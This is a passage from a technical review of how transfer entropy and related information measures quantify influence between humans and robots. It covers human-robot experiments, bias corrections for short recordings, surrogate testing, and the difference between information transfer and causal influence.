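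The transfer from clinician to child was higher when the clinician's movements were less predictable, and lower when the child's were. The same pattern held for transfer from child to clinician. The effect of the clinician's variability fits the kitchen case, since a robot that always goes right conveys nothing. The effect of the child's variability differs from the virtual teacher result, where transfer to the learner rose as the rhythm became less regular. The two findings are compatible because unpredictable movement raises the limit on how much information a partner could provide, but the movement may be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to the partner.

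Bermperidis and colleagues call the unpredictability of a person's movements "motor autonomy", and conclude that increasing it would make people less controllable by other people or by artificial agents. The study does not support such a strong conclusion, because it found only a correlation, without manipulating unpredictability, and involved no artificial agent. Unpredictability is also different from autonomy, since a child who moves at random is hard to predict but not necessarily free to choose.

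### Finding the moves that mattered

Jiang and colleagues tried to find which of a robot's movements made people step closer or further away during a conversation. Designers need this detail to know which movements to change, and an average over a session doesn't provide it. The robot was a tablet on a wheeled base. An operator talked to the participant by video call on the tablet while driving the base forwards or backwards or turning it on the spot. Six people took part in eight sessions, which produced about 15 minutes of data. The conversations covered neutral topics, such as introductions and plans for the coming days, so that the subject would have little effect on where people stood.

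The method adapts one that Jiang, Croft and Burke had used on pairs of people, for instance when one handed the other an object. It works by masked prediction, in which a neural network makes the same prediction with and without part of its input. Ten times a second, the network takes the last two seconds of data on the distance between robot and person and on the robot's forward and turning speeds. From these it predicts the distance a tenth of a second later, as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. It then predicts the same distance again with the older 1.5 seconds of the robot's motion blanked out, keeping the latest half-second of that motion and the full record of distances.

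The score for that moment is the entropy of the masked prediction minus the entropy of the full one, which for bell curves is the logarithm of the ratio of their spreads. If the older motion doesn't change the spread, the score is zero, even if the mean shifts. A robot movement that reliably made people step back could therefore change the prediction a great deal and still score zero, provided the masked and full predictions had the same spread.

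During training, Jiang and colleagues blanked out the older motion at random, so a single network learned to predict both with and without it. This avoids the mismatch that can arise between two separately trained networks. They then smoothed the scores over time, marked every positive peak, and counted the 1.5 seconds of robot motion behind each peak as an influential action.

Both predictions include the robot's latest half-second of motion because the camera was mounted on the robot and measured only the distance between robot and person. When the robot rolls forward, that distance shrinks even if the person stands still, so comparing predictions with and without the robot's motion would class almost any forward move as influential. With the latest motion in both predictions, the network can account for the robot's own effect on the distance, and most of that effect cancels when one entropy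 is subtracted from the other.

This correction also cancels any human reaction that depends only on the last half-second of robot motion, and many human reactions are that fast. The correction is incomplete too, because older motion shows how long the robot has been moving, which can help predict when the operator will stop it. The distance would then become more predictable even if the person did nothing. A camera fixed to the wall, or a motion sensor on the person, would directly separate the person's movement from the robot's.

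The peaks mostly came after the robot finished moving forward or started moving backward. Turning on the spot seemed to make no difference. In the examples that Jiang and colleagues describe, people stepped back once the robot had finished approaching and stepped forward as soon as it began to retreat. They interpret this as people managing their personal space, restoring the gap when the robot comes too close and following when it moves out of conversational range. This explanation is believable and more specific than anything a single average could provide.

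However, the evidence for it is thin. Jiang and colleagues report no significance test and no comparison with shuffled recordings. The earlier method counted a score as a cue only if it was well above its recent average, but here any positive peak was enough, and random fluctuations also have positive peaks. A clustering algorithm sorted the moves into two kinds, but it returns as many groups as the analyst asks for. At ten samples a second, 15 minutes gives about 9,000 scores, but neighbouring scores share most of their data and all of them come from six people.

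Even a significant result would not have isolated the robot's effect. The operator could see and hear the participant, and might have backed the robot away at a natural pause in the conversation, just when the participant was about to shift position anyway. The pause would then have prompted both movements. Because an operator controlled the robot, the partner was also in one sense a person, with the machine supplying only the body.

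### Projected signals compared with the robot's own motion

A robot can also influence people by showing them what it is about to do. Sonawani, Zhou and Ben Amor (2023), in *Projecting Robot Intentions Through Visual Cues*, had 22 people each sort 12 cubes while a robot arm sorted six others on the same table. Everyone did the task in four conditions, in random order. In one, a projector marked the arm's next cube with a red disc for one second. In another, it projected a moving image of the arm onto the table, one second ahead of the real arm. A third condition used both cues, and a fourth used neither.

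Sonawani and colleagues went through the videos by hand and noted the time of each event: the person picking up a cube, the disc appearing, the preview arm stopping and the real arm stopping. Each kind of event became a sequence of ones and zeros. They then computed the transfer entropy from each of the other events to the person's picks, and subtracted the average result from 100 shuffled versions of the source to correct for bias. These are the averages across participants:

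| Source of the transfer to the person's picks | No cue | Disc | Preview | Both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc appears | – | 0.0130 | – | 0.0042 |
| Preview arm stops | – | – | 0.0086 | 0.0148 |
| Real arm stops | 0.0097 | 0.0092 | 0.0048 | 0.0118 |

Sonawani and colleagues conclude that the visual signals influenced people more than the robot's actions did. The figures support this when there was only one cue: the disc and the preview each scored higher than the real arm in the same condition. With both cues, the preview scored higher than the real arm, but the disc scored much lower. They also describe the preview's 0.0086 as higher than the real arm's figure without cues, but that figure is 0.0097.

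It isn't clear that any of these differences are real. Sonawani and colleagues tested finishing times and questionnaire answers for significance, but not the transfer entropies. The recordings were also very short for estimating transfer entropy. They used a history length of nine steps to match the average interval between a person's picks, so the 12 picks in each condition make a sequence of only about a hundred steps. Two nine-step histories of ones and zeros have 262,144 possible combinations. Most would never occur, but the rest would hardly ever repeat in a hundred steps.

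These sequences record when a person picked up a cube, but not which one. The disc shows which cube the arm will take next, so that the person can avoid reaching towards it. A person who used the disc perfectly but kept a constant pace would therefore show no transfer from it. The disc, the preview and the real arm also follow each other in a regular order. When a person reacts to one of them, the others help to predict the reaction too, so transfers computed separately can't show how much each source contributed. Conditioning each transfer on the other two sources could separate their contributions, but it would need much longer recordings.

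With both cues, people finished an average of 1.2 seconds after the robot, compared with 7.1 seconds with no cues (p = 0.01), and they reported less frustration, effort and mental demand. Sonawani and colleagues say that the transfer entropies follow the same trend, and the condition with both cues does have the highest single value and the best finishing time. But the preview alone has a lower value than the real arm without cues, which doesn't fit the trend, and four conditions are too few to establish a relationship. In the canal experiment, which could compare individual pairs, net transfer and team output were unrelated.

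### How large the transfers are

The transfer values from the canal and cube experiments look tiny, ranging from 0.004 to 0.015 (in bits, if Sonawani and colleagues also used base-2 logarithms). In the version of the kitchen example where the robot tosses a coin, a person who copies the robot nine times in ten gives a transfer of 0.531 bits. A transfer of 0.015 bits there would mean copying the robot 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

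However, a partner can have a large influence even when it transfers few bits per step, because the number of bits depends heavily on how often the experimenter samples. Suppose a boat changes direction at unpredictable moments, about once every two seconds, and a computer records 60 times a second whether the direction has just changed. Almost every record is "no change", so the average uncertainty is only 0.070 bits per record. A partner that determined every change of direction could transfer at most that amount, so 0.015 bits would be about a fifth of the maximum.

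In the cube task, a person picks up a cube about once every nine steps. If the timing of these pickups were unpredictable, the uncertainty would be 0.503 bits per step, and the same 0.015 bits would be only 3% of the maximum. Comparing the two experiments would require dividing each transfer by the uncertainty that remains once the person's own past is known, a ratio that neither paper gives.

Comparing conditions within one experiment avoids this problem, as long as the sampling is the same. The difference between the leading and following programs, 0.004 bits, is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, which psychologists would usually call a medium-sized effect. This is probably an overestimate, because the experiments with machine partners had between six and 22 people in each condition, and in samples that small an observed difference has to be fairly large to reach significance. Choosing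 the time gap that gave the strongest effect would have raised the estimate further. A repeat of the canal experiment with the gap fixed in advance at 0.18 seconds would show how much of the difference remains.

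## Estimating influence from short recordings

Entropies computed from the frequencies in a recording, rather than from the true probabilities, are too low on average. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice. Half the time, both tosses land the same way and the observed frequencies give an entropy of zero. Otherwise, they give 1 bit. The average estimate is half a bit, but the true entropy is 1 bit. Walker and Newhall (2018), in *Inferring Information Flow in Spike-train Data Sets using a Trial-Shuffle Method*, trace this to the shape of the entropy curve. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so random errors in a frequency lower the entropy more than they raise it. After n observations of a two-way choice, the shortfall is about 0.72/n bits.

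Transfer entropy is one entropy minus another, and a short recording tends to make the estimates of both too low. The error is larger for the second, because estimating it means dividing the same recording into more cases, with fewer observations of each. The difference therefore comes out too high, and a recording of two players who ignore each other will nearly always show some transfer between them.

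### How much false transfer to expect

Each probability that the analyst has to estimate lowers the entropy by about 1/(2N ln 2) bits, where N is the number of steps in the recording. Suppose the person has A possible actions and S possible pasts. Each past needs A − 1 probabilities, because the last one follows from the others, which makes S(A − 1) in all. Including a partner with B possible pasts multiplies that number by B. The expected difference between the two entropies, for players who are in fact independent, is

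false transfer ≈ S(A − 1)(B − 1) / (2N ln 2)

Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, derives an equivalent formula for players who choose all their actions equally often. With two pots, one step of history for each player and 300 steps, it gives 2 × 1 × 1 / (2 × 300 × 0.693), or about 0.005 bits. Though small, this value is within the range of transfers reported for the canal and cube experiments. A person who copied a coin-tossing robot 54% of the time would produce about the same transfer.

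In a kitchen with six stations and 400 steps, the formula gives 6 × 5 × 5 / (2 × 400 × 0.693), or about 0.27 bits. This is a crude estimate because the formula assumes that every combination of the person's past, the partner's past and the person's next action occurs many times. Here there are 216 combinations and only 400 steps, an average of fewer than two steps per combination, and about 34 combinations will never occur. Kirkley also gives an exact sum over all possible counts, which comes to about 0.33 bits in this case. The formula fails with longer histories. For the cube-sorting recordings, with nine steps of history and about a hundred steps of data, it gives about 1,900 bits per step, although the true value cannot exceed 1 bit.

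Subtracting one direction from the other removes the error only if both directions have the same number of cases. Suppose the person has six actions, the robot has two, and neither influences the other. Over 400 steps, the formula gives 0.054 bits of false transfer to the person and 0.018 bits to the robot, so the robot appears to lead after subtraction.

### Surrogate tests

The analyst uses surrogate data to find the values the estimator produces when there is no link. After computing the transfer entropy from the real recording, the analyst shuffles the partner's record, leaves the person's record unchanged, and recomputes the transfer entropy with the same histories and lag. Doing the shuffle and recomputation 999 times gives a distribution of false transfers. If 19 of the 999 surrogates have a transfer entropy at least as high as the real recording's, the p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1)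 = 0.02, where the added ones count the real recording among the possible outcomes.

For long recordings, a theoretical distribution can replace the shuffling. In *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish*, Crosato, Jiang and colleagues (2017) assumed normally distributed data, for which false transfers, measured with natural logarithms and multiplied by 2N, follow a chi-squared distribution. False transfers estimated from counts do too, with S(A − 1)(B − 1) degrees of freedom. For two pots and 300 steps, the average false transfer is 0.005 bits, but one unrelated pair in 20 will exceed 0.014 bits.

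Surrogates can also correct the estimate. *Effective transfer entropy* is the estimate minus the average surrogate value. If the recording gives 0.012 bits and the surrogates average 0.005, the effective transfer entropy is 0.007 bits. This subtraction doesn't show whether chance could explain the estimate, which depends on how widely the surrogate values vary.

Everything rests on how the analyst shuffles. A good surrogate breaks the link between partner and person and leaves the rest of the partner's behaviour as it was. The common methods differ in how close they come:

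| What the analyst shuffles | What survives of the partner's behaviour | What disappears along with the link |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | How often each action occurs | Habits, rhythm and trends |
| Blocks, such as a minute each | Habits and rhythm within a block | Trends over the session |
| Whole histories, each kept intact | Short-term habits | The order of the histories, and trends |
| The starting point, by sliding the record along in time | Nearly everything | The stage of the session at which things happened |
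| Sessions, by using the partner's record from another one | Everything, including trends | Adjustments to this particular person |

Shuffling single steps is the simplest method, but it can overcorrect. Suppose a robot strictly alternates between the pots, the person ignores it, and the analyst uses two steps of the robot's history and one of the person's. Only two robot histories occur, left-right and right-left. After shuffling, all four occur, so the same number of steps is spread over more cases than in the real recording. Over 300 steps, false transfer averages 0.005 bits in the real recordings and 0.014 bits in the surrogates, and the effective transfer is about −0.010 bits.

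Papana, Kugiumtzis and Larsson (2011), in *Reducing the Bias of Causality Measures*, found this error in simulations and proposed shuffling whole histories instead. They generated 100 pairs of unconnected chaotic series, each 512 steps long, and tried 16 combinations of history lengths. For each combination, they tested whether a measure's average was zero in each direction and whether the two averages were equal. Without added noise, effective transfer entropy failed at least two of the three tests for every combination and tended to go negative. Their corrected version passed all three tests for every combination, while the uncorrected estimate passed all three for only four. On a second, slower-moving system, the correction still failed when the histories were short. Shuffling histories and shuffling steps are the same when the history is one step long, so the choice matters only for longer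 histories.

Shifting the partner's record by a minute or two, and wrapping the end round to the start, keeps nearly all of its structure. Papana and colleagues found that this method also gave values near zero for unconnected series. It works poorly for regular rhythms, such as fingers swinging once a second, because shifting by a whole number of swings puts the two records back in step.

The partner's record from another session is often the best baseline for joint tasks. Walker and Newhall tested this kind of borrowing on simulated nerve cells recorded over 64 short trials, comparing it with three ways of rearranging the timing of a cell's pulses within a trial. Borrowing from another trial and shuffling the intervals between pulses detected the most real connections, and scattering the pulses at random detected the fewest. At a nominal 5% level, borrowing flagged 3.6% to 7.7% of unconnected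 pairs, while shuffling intervals flagged 4.5% to 10%. Walker and Newhall point out that the borrowed baseline also includes any similarity that comes from the task itself, such as everyone slowing down at the same stage. The method requires the partner's behaviour to differ between sessions. If a robot follows the same script every time, the borrowed record is identical to the real one and the test can't detect anything.

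Researchers can also use surrogates to test single moments. Crosato and colleagues kept the local transfer entropy at every step of every surrogate, about 371 million values in all, and compared each real value with them. In a 5% test, 450 of every 9,000 values would pass by chance, so they set a stricter threshold that limits the share of false discoveries among the moments they report.

### Reduced transfer entropy

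Kirkley's paper gives a correction that needs no shuffling. It treats the person's record as a message to a receiver who already has both players' pasts. Transfer entropy measures how much shorter the message can be if the receiver uses the partner's past as well as the person's own. But to use these pasts, the receiver also needs a table showing how often each action followed each combination of them. The ordinary formula leaves out the information needed to send that table, while *reduced transfer entropy* includes it.

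If a past occurred n times, each time followed by one of A actions, its row in the table has (n + A − 1 choose A − 1) possible forms, and specifying the row takes the base-2 logarithm of that number in bits. With two pots and 300 steps, the person's past alone gives two rows of about 150 observations, which need 2 × log₂ 151 = 14.5 bits. Adding the robot's past gives four rows of about 75, which need 4 × log₂ 76 = 25.0 bits. Kirkley also replaces the usual entropies with exact counts of the sequences that fit each table, which offsets 5.9 of the extra 10.5 bits. The reduced transfer entropy is therefore positive only if the robot's past saves more than 4.6 bits over the whole recording, or 0.015 bits per step.

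For unrelated series, the result is usually negative, and the analyst reads it as zero. In the two-pot example, two unrelated players would get a positive value about 4% of the time over 300 steps and about 0.4% over 3,000. A shuffling test at the 5% level has the same false alarm rate however long the recording is.

Kirkley tested the measure on artificial series with adjustable amounts of noise, expressing each estimate as a share of its largest possible value. With two symbols, three steps of history and 100 steps of data, the ordinary estimate never fell below about 35%, even when noise had overwhelmed the link between the series. With 1,000 steps, this floor dropped to about 5%. Even long recordings can give false estimates of influence when there are many possible actions. With 25 symbols and 10,000 steps, the ordinary estimate for unrelated series stayed between 20% and 25%, close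 to the 22% that the formula for false transfer predicts. The reduced measure removed this floor.

The tests on real data are harder to interpret because nobody knows which links are real. In hourly air-quality readings from 18 stations in Hong Kong, the shuffling test found 93 links at the 5% level and 32 after a correction for testing so many pairs, while reduced transfer entropy found 20. In records of armed conflict in Nigerian states, the reduced measure found the most links, so it is not simply a stricter test. A negative value means the recording is too short for the partner's past to save more information than it takes to describe the table, so the partner may still have had an influence.

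### Continuous movement

Walking speed and hand position have no natural list of actions to count. The simplest solution is to sort the values into bins, such as slow, medium and fast. With one step of history, the false transfer grows roughly with the cube of the number of bins. Over 400 steps, it is 0.02 bits with three bins and 0.27 bits with six. But if "medium" covers a wide range of speeds, the person's recorded past leaves out details that would help predict the next speed, and the partner's record may supply them even if the person is ignoring the partner.

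Some analysts record only how successive values rank by size. Three successive speeds can fall into six orders, such as rising throughout, and each order becomes a symbol. In simulations by Papana and colleagues, estimates from this version varied less between recordings but were more sensitive to the choice of history length.

Nearest-neighbour estimation avoids bins. The usual method comes from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, and later researchers extended it to transfer entropy. Each moment becomes a point whose coordinates are the person's next speed, the person's past and the partner's past. For each point, the computer finds the distance to the k-th nearest other point, using the largest difference on any coordinate. It then counts how many points lie within that distance when it ignores some of the coordinates:

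T = ψ(k) + average of [ψ(n₁ + 1) − ψ(n₂ + 1) − ψ(n₃ + 1)]

Here n₁ counts the neighbours that match on the person's past alone, n₂ those that match on the person's past and next speed, and n₃ those that match on both players' pasts. ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so the analyst must divide the result by ln 2 to convert it to bits. The formula compares the proportion of moments with similar next speeds among those that match on both pasts with the proportion among those that match on the person's past alone. If the first proportion is higher, the partner's past is informative and T is positive.

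The neighbourhoods shrink where data are plentiful and grow where they are scarce, which usually makes the method more accurate than fixed bins. But when a computer records movement 60 times a second, the nearest neighbour of a moment is often the next frame, which is almost the same observation. Researchers usually fix this by excluding neighbours recorded within about a second of that moment.

Hashimoto, Aung and colleagues (2026), in *Speed, slope, and synchrony*, used this estimator with k = 2 on satellite tracks of human search-and-rescue teams to test whether a leader's speed helped predict a follower's. They compared each result with 1,000 surrogates made by shuffling the leader's speed in 60-second blocks. Nearest-neighbour estimates can be negative when two series are unrelated, and Hashimoto and colleagues set such values to zero. This is harmless for a single pair, but an average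 over many unrelated pairs would again show positive transfer where there is none.

A neural network can also estimate influence by learning to predict the person's movement with and without the partner's past, as in the masked-prediction experiment. Other networks learn to tell real pairs of records from mismatched ones, and how well they do this gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Networks can handle video and long histories, which the other methods cannot, but they can also memorise the recordings. The analyst should therefore test them on people whose data was not used in training.

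*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves a limit on estimating mutual information without assumptions about the distribution. The largest lower bound that any method can certify with high confidence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so certifying 20 bits takes roughly a million samples. This rarely matters for transfer per step, which is usually far below 1 bit, but it does matter for the directed information of a whole interaction. If each session counts as one sample, 24 sessions can certify only about 5 bits, so larger totals depend on an assumption, such as the same probabilities applying at every step.

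### Learning, fatigue and reaction times

That assumption often fails with people, who learn and get tired. Suppose a person and a robot ignore each other, but both choose the left pot nine times in ten during the first half of the session and the right pot nine times in ten during the second. The person switches because they are tired of walking, and the robot switches because it is following a timetable. The transfer is zero within either half, but with one step of history, the full recording gives 0.091 bits in each direction, because either one's last choice helps an observer work out which half of the session it is and so predict the other's next choice.

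Shuffling single steps would destroy the robot's trend and make this transfer look highly significant. A record from another session would have the same timetable and produce about the same 0.091 bits, so the transfer would correctly come out as not significant. Analysing each half separately also works, but it doubles the false transfer from counts. A practice period before the recording removes some of the learning.

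Reaction times also vary from moment to moment. Suppose the robot makes each choice by tossing a coin and the person copies it nine times in ten, but half the time the person responds to the robot's last choice and half the time to the one before. With one step of history for each, the transfer falls from 0.531 bits to 0.12. Including two steps of the robot's history raises it to only 0.25 bits, because an observer can't tell which of the two choices the person is copying. A low transfer may therefore mean that the person responds weakly or responds after varying delays.

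When the right delay is uncertain, trying many lags and keeping the best makes a false positive more likely. If 50 lags gave independent results, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% test with no real link would be 92%. Neighbouring lags give similar results, so the true figure is lower, but it is still far above 5%. Crosato and colleagues tried 50 lags, from 0.02 to 1 second, and divided the significance threshold for each by 50. This guards against false positives but can miss weak effects. Analysts can instead repeat the whole search on every surrogate and compare the best result from the real data with the best from each surrogate. Walker and Newhall take the maximum over a range of delays for every pair of cells and apply the same estimation to their shuffled trials.

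Hashimoto and colleagues chose both the leaders and the lags from the recordings they analysed, taking the lags from the peak correlation between teammates' movements. This gives the real data an advantage over the surrogates unless the surrogates go through the same selection. Choosing the lag from pilot data avoids this problem, as does choosing it from half of the pairs and testing it on the other half.

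### Pairs, not time steps

Recording 20 pairs for five minutes each at 60 frames a second gives 18,000 frames per pair, but the sample size is still 20. A test that treats every frame as an independent observation can show that these particular pairs interacted, but not that other pairs would. In the fish study, Crosato and colleagues had more than 9 million positions, but these came from ten one-hour trials with five fish each, so any claim about fish in general rests on ten groups.

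Pooling the pairs into one long recording can also create transfer. Suppose the two halves of the session in the earlier example were instead two pairs, one in which both players favour the left pot and one in which both favour the right. The arithmetic would be the same, and the pooled data would show 0.091 bits of transfer even though no player responds to their partner. Crosato and colleagues pooled the data from their fish, on the stated assumption that all of them behaved alike throughout. People differ in pace and habits, so it is safer to estimate the transfer for each pair separately.

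Each pair needs its own surrogates. In simulations by Walker and Newhall, the estimated transfer between unconnected cells rose steeply with the cells' activity. A lively person may likewise show more false transfer than a quiet one, so a version of a robot that makes people move more may seem to influence them more. Subtracting each pair's own surrogate average removes much of this difference.

The analysis gives one number per pair, and the statistical test uses those numbers. Its null hypothesis is that there is no transfer on average and that positive and negative values are equally likely. The analyst flips the signs of the pairs' values in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as extreme as the observed one. Five pairs have only 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Recording the same five pairs for longer cannot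 bring this test's p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Counting the pairs with a significant result instead tests whether any of them show a link. Out of 20 unrelated pairs, one will pass a 5% test on average, and four or more will pass less than 2% of the time. This test requires independent pairs, which the rescue study lacks because its 18 searchers formed six teams and followers in the same team shared a leader.

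### A workable procedure

1. Before collecting data, choose the actions to record, the sampling rate, the histories and the range of lags. The formula for false transfer shows how much detail the recording can support. With one step of history, getting the false transfer down to 0.001 bits takes about 1,400 steps if each player has two actions, and about 108,000 if each has six. Merging similar actions is usually more practical than recording for that long.

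2. Run the whole analysis on simulated pairs. Some should ignore each other while drifting in the same way over the session, and others should respond with a known strength and a variable delay. If the analysis finds transfer in the first group or misses it in the second, change the design before recruiting anyone.

3. For each real pair, estimate the transfer and compute at least 1,000 surrogates. Borrow the partner's record from other sessions if its behaviour varies between them, and otherwise slide the record in time. There may be too few sessions for 1,000 different swaps, in which case combine the two methods. Repeat any search over lags on every surrogate, then subtract the surrogate average from the real estimate.

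4. Keep one value per pair, including the negative ones. If every pair worked under two conditions, take the difference within each pair and test it by flipping signs. If chance assigned the pairs to conditions, reshuffle the condition labels among whole pairs instead. To get a confidence interval, resample whole pairs, not frames.

5. Report the raw estimate, the surrogate average and the number of pairs, along with the transfer as a share of the uncertainty that remains once the person's own past is known. Then check whether the transfer survives when the analysis includes a longer history for the person.

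## Where information transfer and causal influence come apart

Recording a person and a robot in a shared kitchen for long enough would remove sampling error and let an analyst know every probability exactly. Even then, transfer entropy could be at its maximum when the robot has no influence on the person, and zero when the robot's influence is strong.

### Four kitchens with unlimited data

Suppose a display shows one of two pots at random at each step. The robot goes to that pot at once. The person reads the display more slowly and goes there one step later, ignoring the robot. An observer who has watched only the person has 1 bit of uncertainty about the person's next choice, and also watching the robot removes that uncertainty, because the person is about to go where the robot has just been. The transfer entropy from robot to person is therefore 1 bit per step, the maximum for a choice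 between two pots. But the robot has no influence on the person, who would make the same choice even if someone pushed the robot to the other pot.

Schreiber wanted his measure to exclude whatever two players share through a common history or a common input. Conditioning on the person's own past accounts for the history but not the display, because the display's latest signal has not yet affected the person. Adding the display's record to both entropies brings the transfer to zero, but this does not rule out influence by the robot. The robot always follows the display, so a person who copied the robot and never looked at the display would leave the same recording, and the corrected transfer would again be zero. The correction worked for the lamp in the screened kitchen because the robot did not follow the lamp one time in ten, which showed what the person did when the robot's action did not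 match the lamp.

Now remove the display and let the robot stand at the left pot all day. The person picks left one time in ten, as in the original kitchen. The robot's record never changes, so it tells an observer nothing and the transfer is zero. In an empty kitchen the person would pick left nine times in ten. Measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, that is a difference of 2.54 bits. (Whether blocking a pot counts as coercion is a separate question.)

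A robot can also move at every step and still show no transfer. Suppose it picks one of two pots by coin toss and then alternates between them, while the person copies its last choice. The person soon alternates too, so their own past predicts their next choice perfectly and the transfer is zero. But if someone held the robot at the left pot for two steps, the person would go left twice in a row.

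Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, give an example in which no recording can show whether two players influence each other. In one pair, the players start at different pots and each copies the other's last choice. In a second pair, the players also start at different pots, but each switches at every step out of habit and ignores the other. Both pairs swap places forever, and information transfer is zero in both, although only the players in the first pair are responding to each other.

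The last kitchen uses an earlier rule. The robot tosses a coin at each step to choose a pot, and the person stays put after the robot goes left and switches after it goes right. This is an exclusive-or, since the person goes left if both players were last at the same pot and right otherwise. The transfer from the robot to the person is 1 bit, although neither player's last choice alone helps predict the person's next one.

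### Prediction or flow

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, used the exclusive-or rule to argue that transfer entropy does not measure a flow of information. They say information has flowed from one process to another only if its cause lies solely in the past of the process it came from. The usual calculation starts with the person's past, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, then adds the robot's past, which removes it, and so attributes the whole bit to the robot. An analyst could just as well add the two pasts in the opposite order, which would attribute the whole bit to the person. James and colleagues conclude that the bit comes from both pasts jointly, and that transfer entropy overestimates the flow from the robot.

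They blame a common misreading of conditional mutual information, that conditioning on the person's past only subtracts what that past contributes. Conditioning can also add information that the person's past and the machine's provide only in combination, as in the example of the heavy and light soup.

In the opposite example, two robots in the kitchen choose by coin toss, and the person goes left if the robots' last choices matched and right if they differed. The information transfer from each robot to the person is zero, so an analyst who tested one robot at a time would detect no influence, even though the two together determine every move the person makes. Conditioning on the other robot's past raises each transfer to 1 bit.

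The best reply to the critique came before it, in Lizier and Prokopenko's (2008) *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*. The paper distinguishes how much knowing the source helps to predict the target from how much changing the source would alter the target. Transfer entropy measures the first. On this view, it is not an effect size, and a transfer of zero from the alternating robot is a correct result about prediction. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty and reject only its interpretation as flow or transfer.

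Lizier and Prokopenko still use the word "transfer", but only for sources already known to be causes. They computed transfer entropy on a cellular automaton in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two immediate neighbours. A cell two places away cannot affect that next state, yet the transfer entropy from it was positive because its state was correlated with that of a real cause. The same applies to the robot in the kitchen with the display. Lizier and Prokopenko therefore advise establishing the causes first, by intervention where possible, and then computing transfer entropy. Studies of people and robots have often computed transfer entropy first and treated it as evidence that the robot influenced the person.

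If influence is defined by comparison with a stated alternative, the exclusive-or kitchen poses little problem. Whatever the person did last, moving the robot to the other pot would change where the person goes next, so 1 bit seems fair. The critique matters more for dividing credit or blame between the two players. The display and the alternating robot are more serious problems for measuring influence, and they require a different calculation.

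### Imposing the robot's action

Ay and Polani's *information flow* replaces observed actions with imposed ones. From robot to person, it is

I(Y→X′) = Σ p(y) Σ p(x′|ŷ) log₂ [ p(x′|ŷ) / Σ p(y\*) p(x′|ŷ\*) ]

The hat means that someone has put the robot at pot y, whatever it would otherwise have done. The fraction compares the probability of the person's next choice after that intervention with its average over all the places y\* where someone might have put the robot. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) notes that without the hats, the formula is ordinary mutual information. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes the version with hats as the mutual information that an experimenter would find after randomising the source with its usual probabilities.

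An analyst can also impose background conditions, such as the person's last choice, and average over them. With that choice imposed, the four kitchens give these figures, in bits per step:

| Kitchen | Transfer entropy | Information flow | What changing the robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A display cues the robot, then the person | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| The robot always blocks the left pot | 0 | 0 | Raise left choices from 10% to 90%, if the robot left |
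| The robot alternates and the person copies it | 0 | 1 | Take the person wherever the robot went |
| The person follows the exclusive-or rule | 1 | 1 | Reverse the person's next choice |

Information flow also differs between Ay and Polani's two pairs. It is 1 bit for the players who copy each other and zero for those who switch out of habit.

The measure fails for the blocking robot, and for any robot that always acts the same way, because its formula weights each imposed action by how often that action normally occurs. The blocking robot is always at the left pot, so that position gets all the weight and there is nothing to compare it with. Giving both pots equal weight would produce 0.531 bits, as in the original kitchen, but would still leave out the comparison with an empty kitchen.

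Information flow also depends on which other variables the analyst imposes. If the analyst does not impose the person's last choice in the exclusive-or kitchen, the flow drops from 1 bit to zero, because on average the person is equally likely to go to either pot wherever the robot is. James and colleagues conjecture that information flow therefore shares transfer entropy's fault of mixing individual and joint effects. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) adds that information flow has no chain rule. The flow from two robots together need not equal the flow from one plus the flow from the other with the first imposed, so an analyst can't use it to divide the total between them.

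Recordings can sometimes take the place of interventions. Suppose the analyst has recorded a set of variables u that the robot's action does not affect and that block every indirect path into that action. Then the back-door adjustment, which Lizier and Prokopenko take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, gives

p(x′|ŷ) = Σ p(x′|y,u) p(u)

In the kitchen with the display, u is the display's signal. Using the formula requires data on how the person responds to every combination of signal and robot position, but half of those combinations never occur when the robot always follows the display.

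Ay and Polani show that causal influence can depend on how someone would respond to combinations of inputs that never occur in the recorded data. Suppose two kitchen robots always go to the same pot because they follow the same signal. One person copies the first robot. Another copies the robots when they agree and would toss a coin if they disagreed. Recordings of the two people would be identical, but if an experimenter sets the second robot's position, the information flow from the first robot is 1 bit to the first person and only 0.31 bits to the second.

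When neither intervention nor adjustment is possible, Lizier and Prokopenko suggest using transfer entropy with the history limited to direct causes. For prediction, by contrast, the history should be as long as possible. In one of their automata, the average information flow between neighbouring cells was 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy with 16 steps of history gave 0.080 bits, or 0.193 after conditioning on the other neighbour. With one step of history and the same conditioning, it gave 0.521. Leaving out a person's own past gives 1 bit both for the person who copies the alternating robot and for the players who switch out of habit. This is correct for the copier, whose own past is not a cause, but wrong for the habitual switchers. To use the method, an analyst must therefore already know most of the causal structure it is supposed to discover.

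Under certain conditions, directed information comes closer to an intervention than transfer entropy does. *Directed Information* (2026) derives that the average gap between observing the robot's whole record and imposing it equals the directed information from the person to the robot. If nothing outside the pair drives them both, subtracting that feedback from what the observed record conveys leaves what the imposed record would convey. The alternating robot ignores the person, so its gap is zero. Yet its directed information to the person is 1 bit for the whole session, however long, because the coin toss at the start is the only thing about the robot that varies.

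### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

James and colleagues suggested separating what the robot's past contributes by itself from what it contributes only in combination. *Partial information decomposition*, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, is an attempt to do this. It splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts. Here the sources are the two players' pasts and the target is the person's next choice:

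- R, redundant information, which either past supplies;
- U₁, which only the person's past supplies;
- U₂, which only the robot's past supplies;
- S, synergistic information, which only the two together supply.

The person's past alone carries R + U₁, the robot's past alone carries R + U₂, and both together carry R + U₁ + U₂ + S. Subtracting the first total from the third gives the transfer entropy, U₂ + S, as *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014) also sets out.

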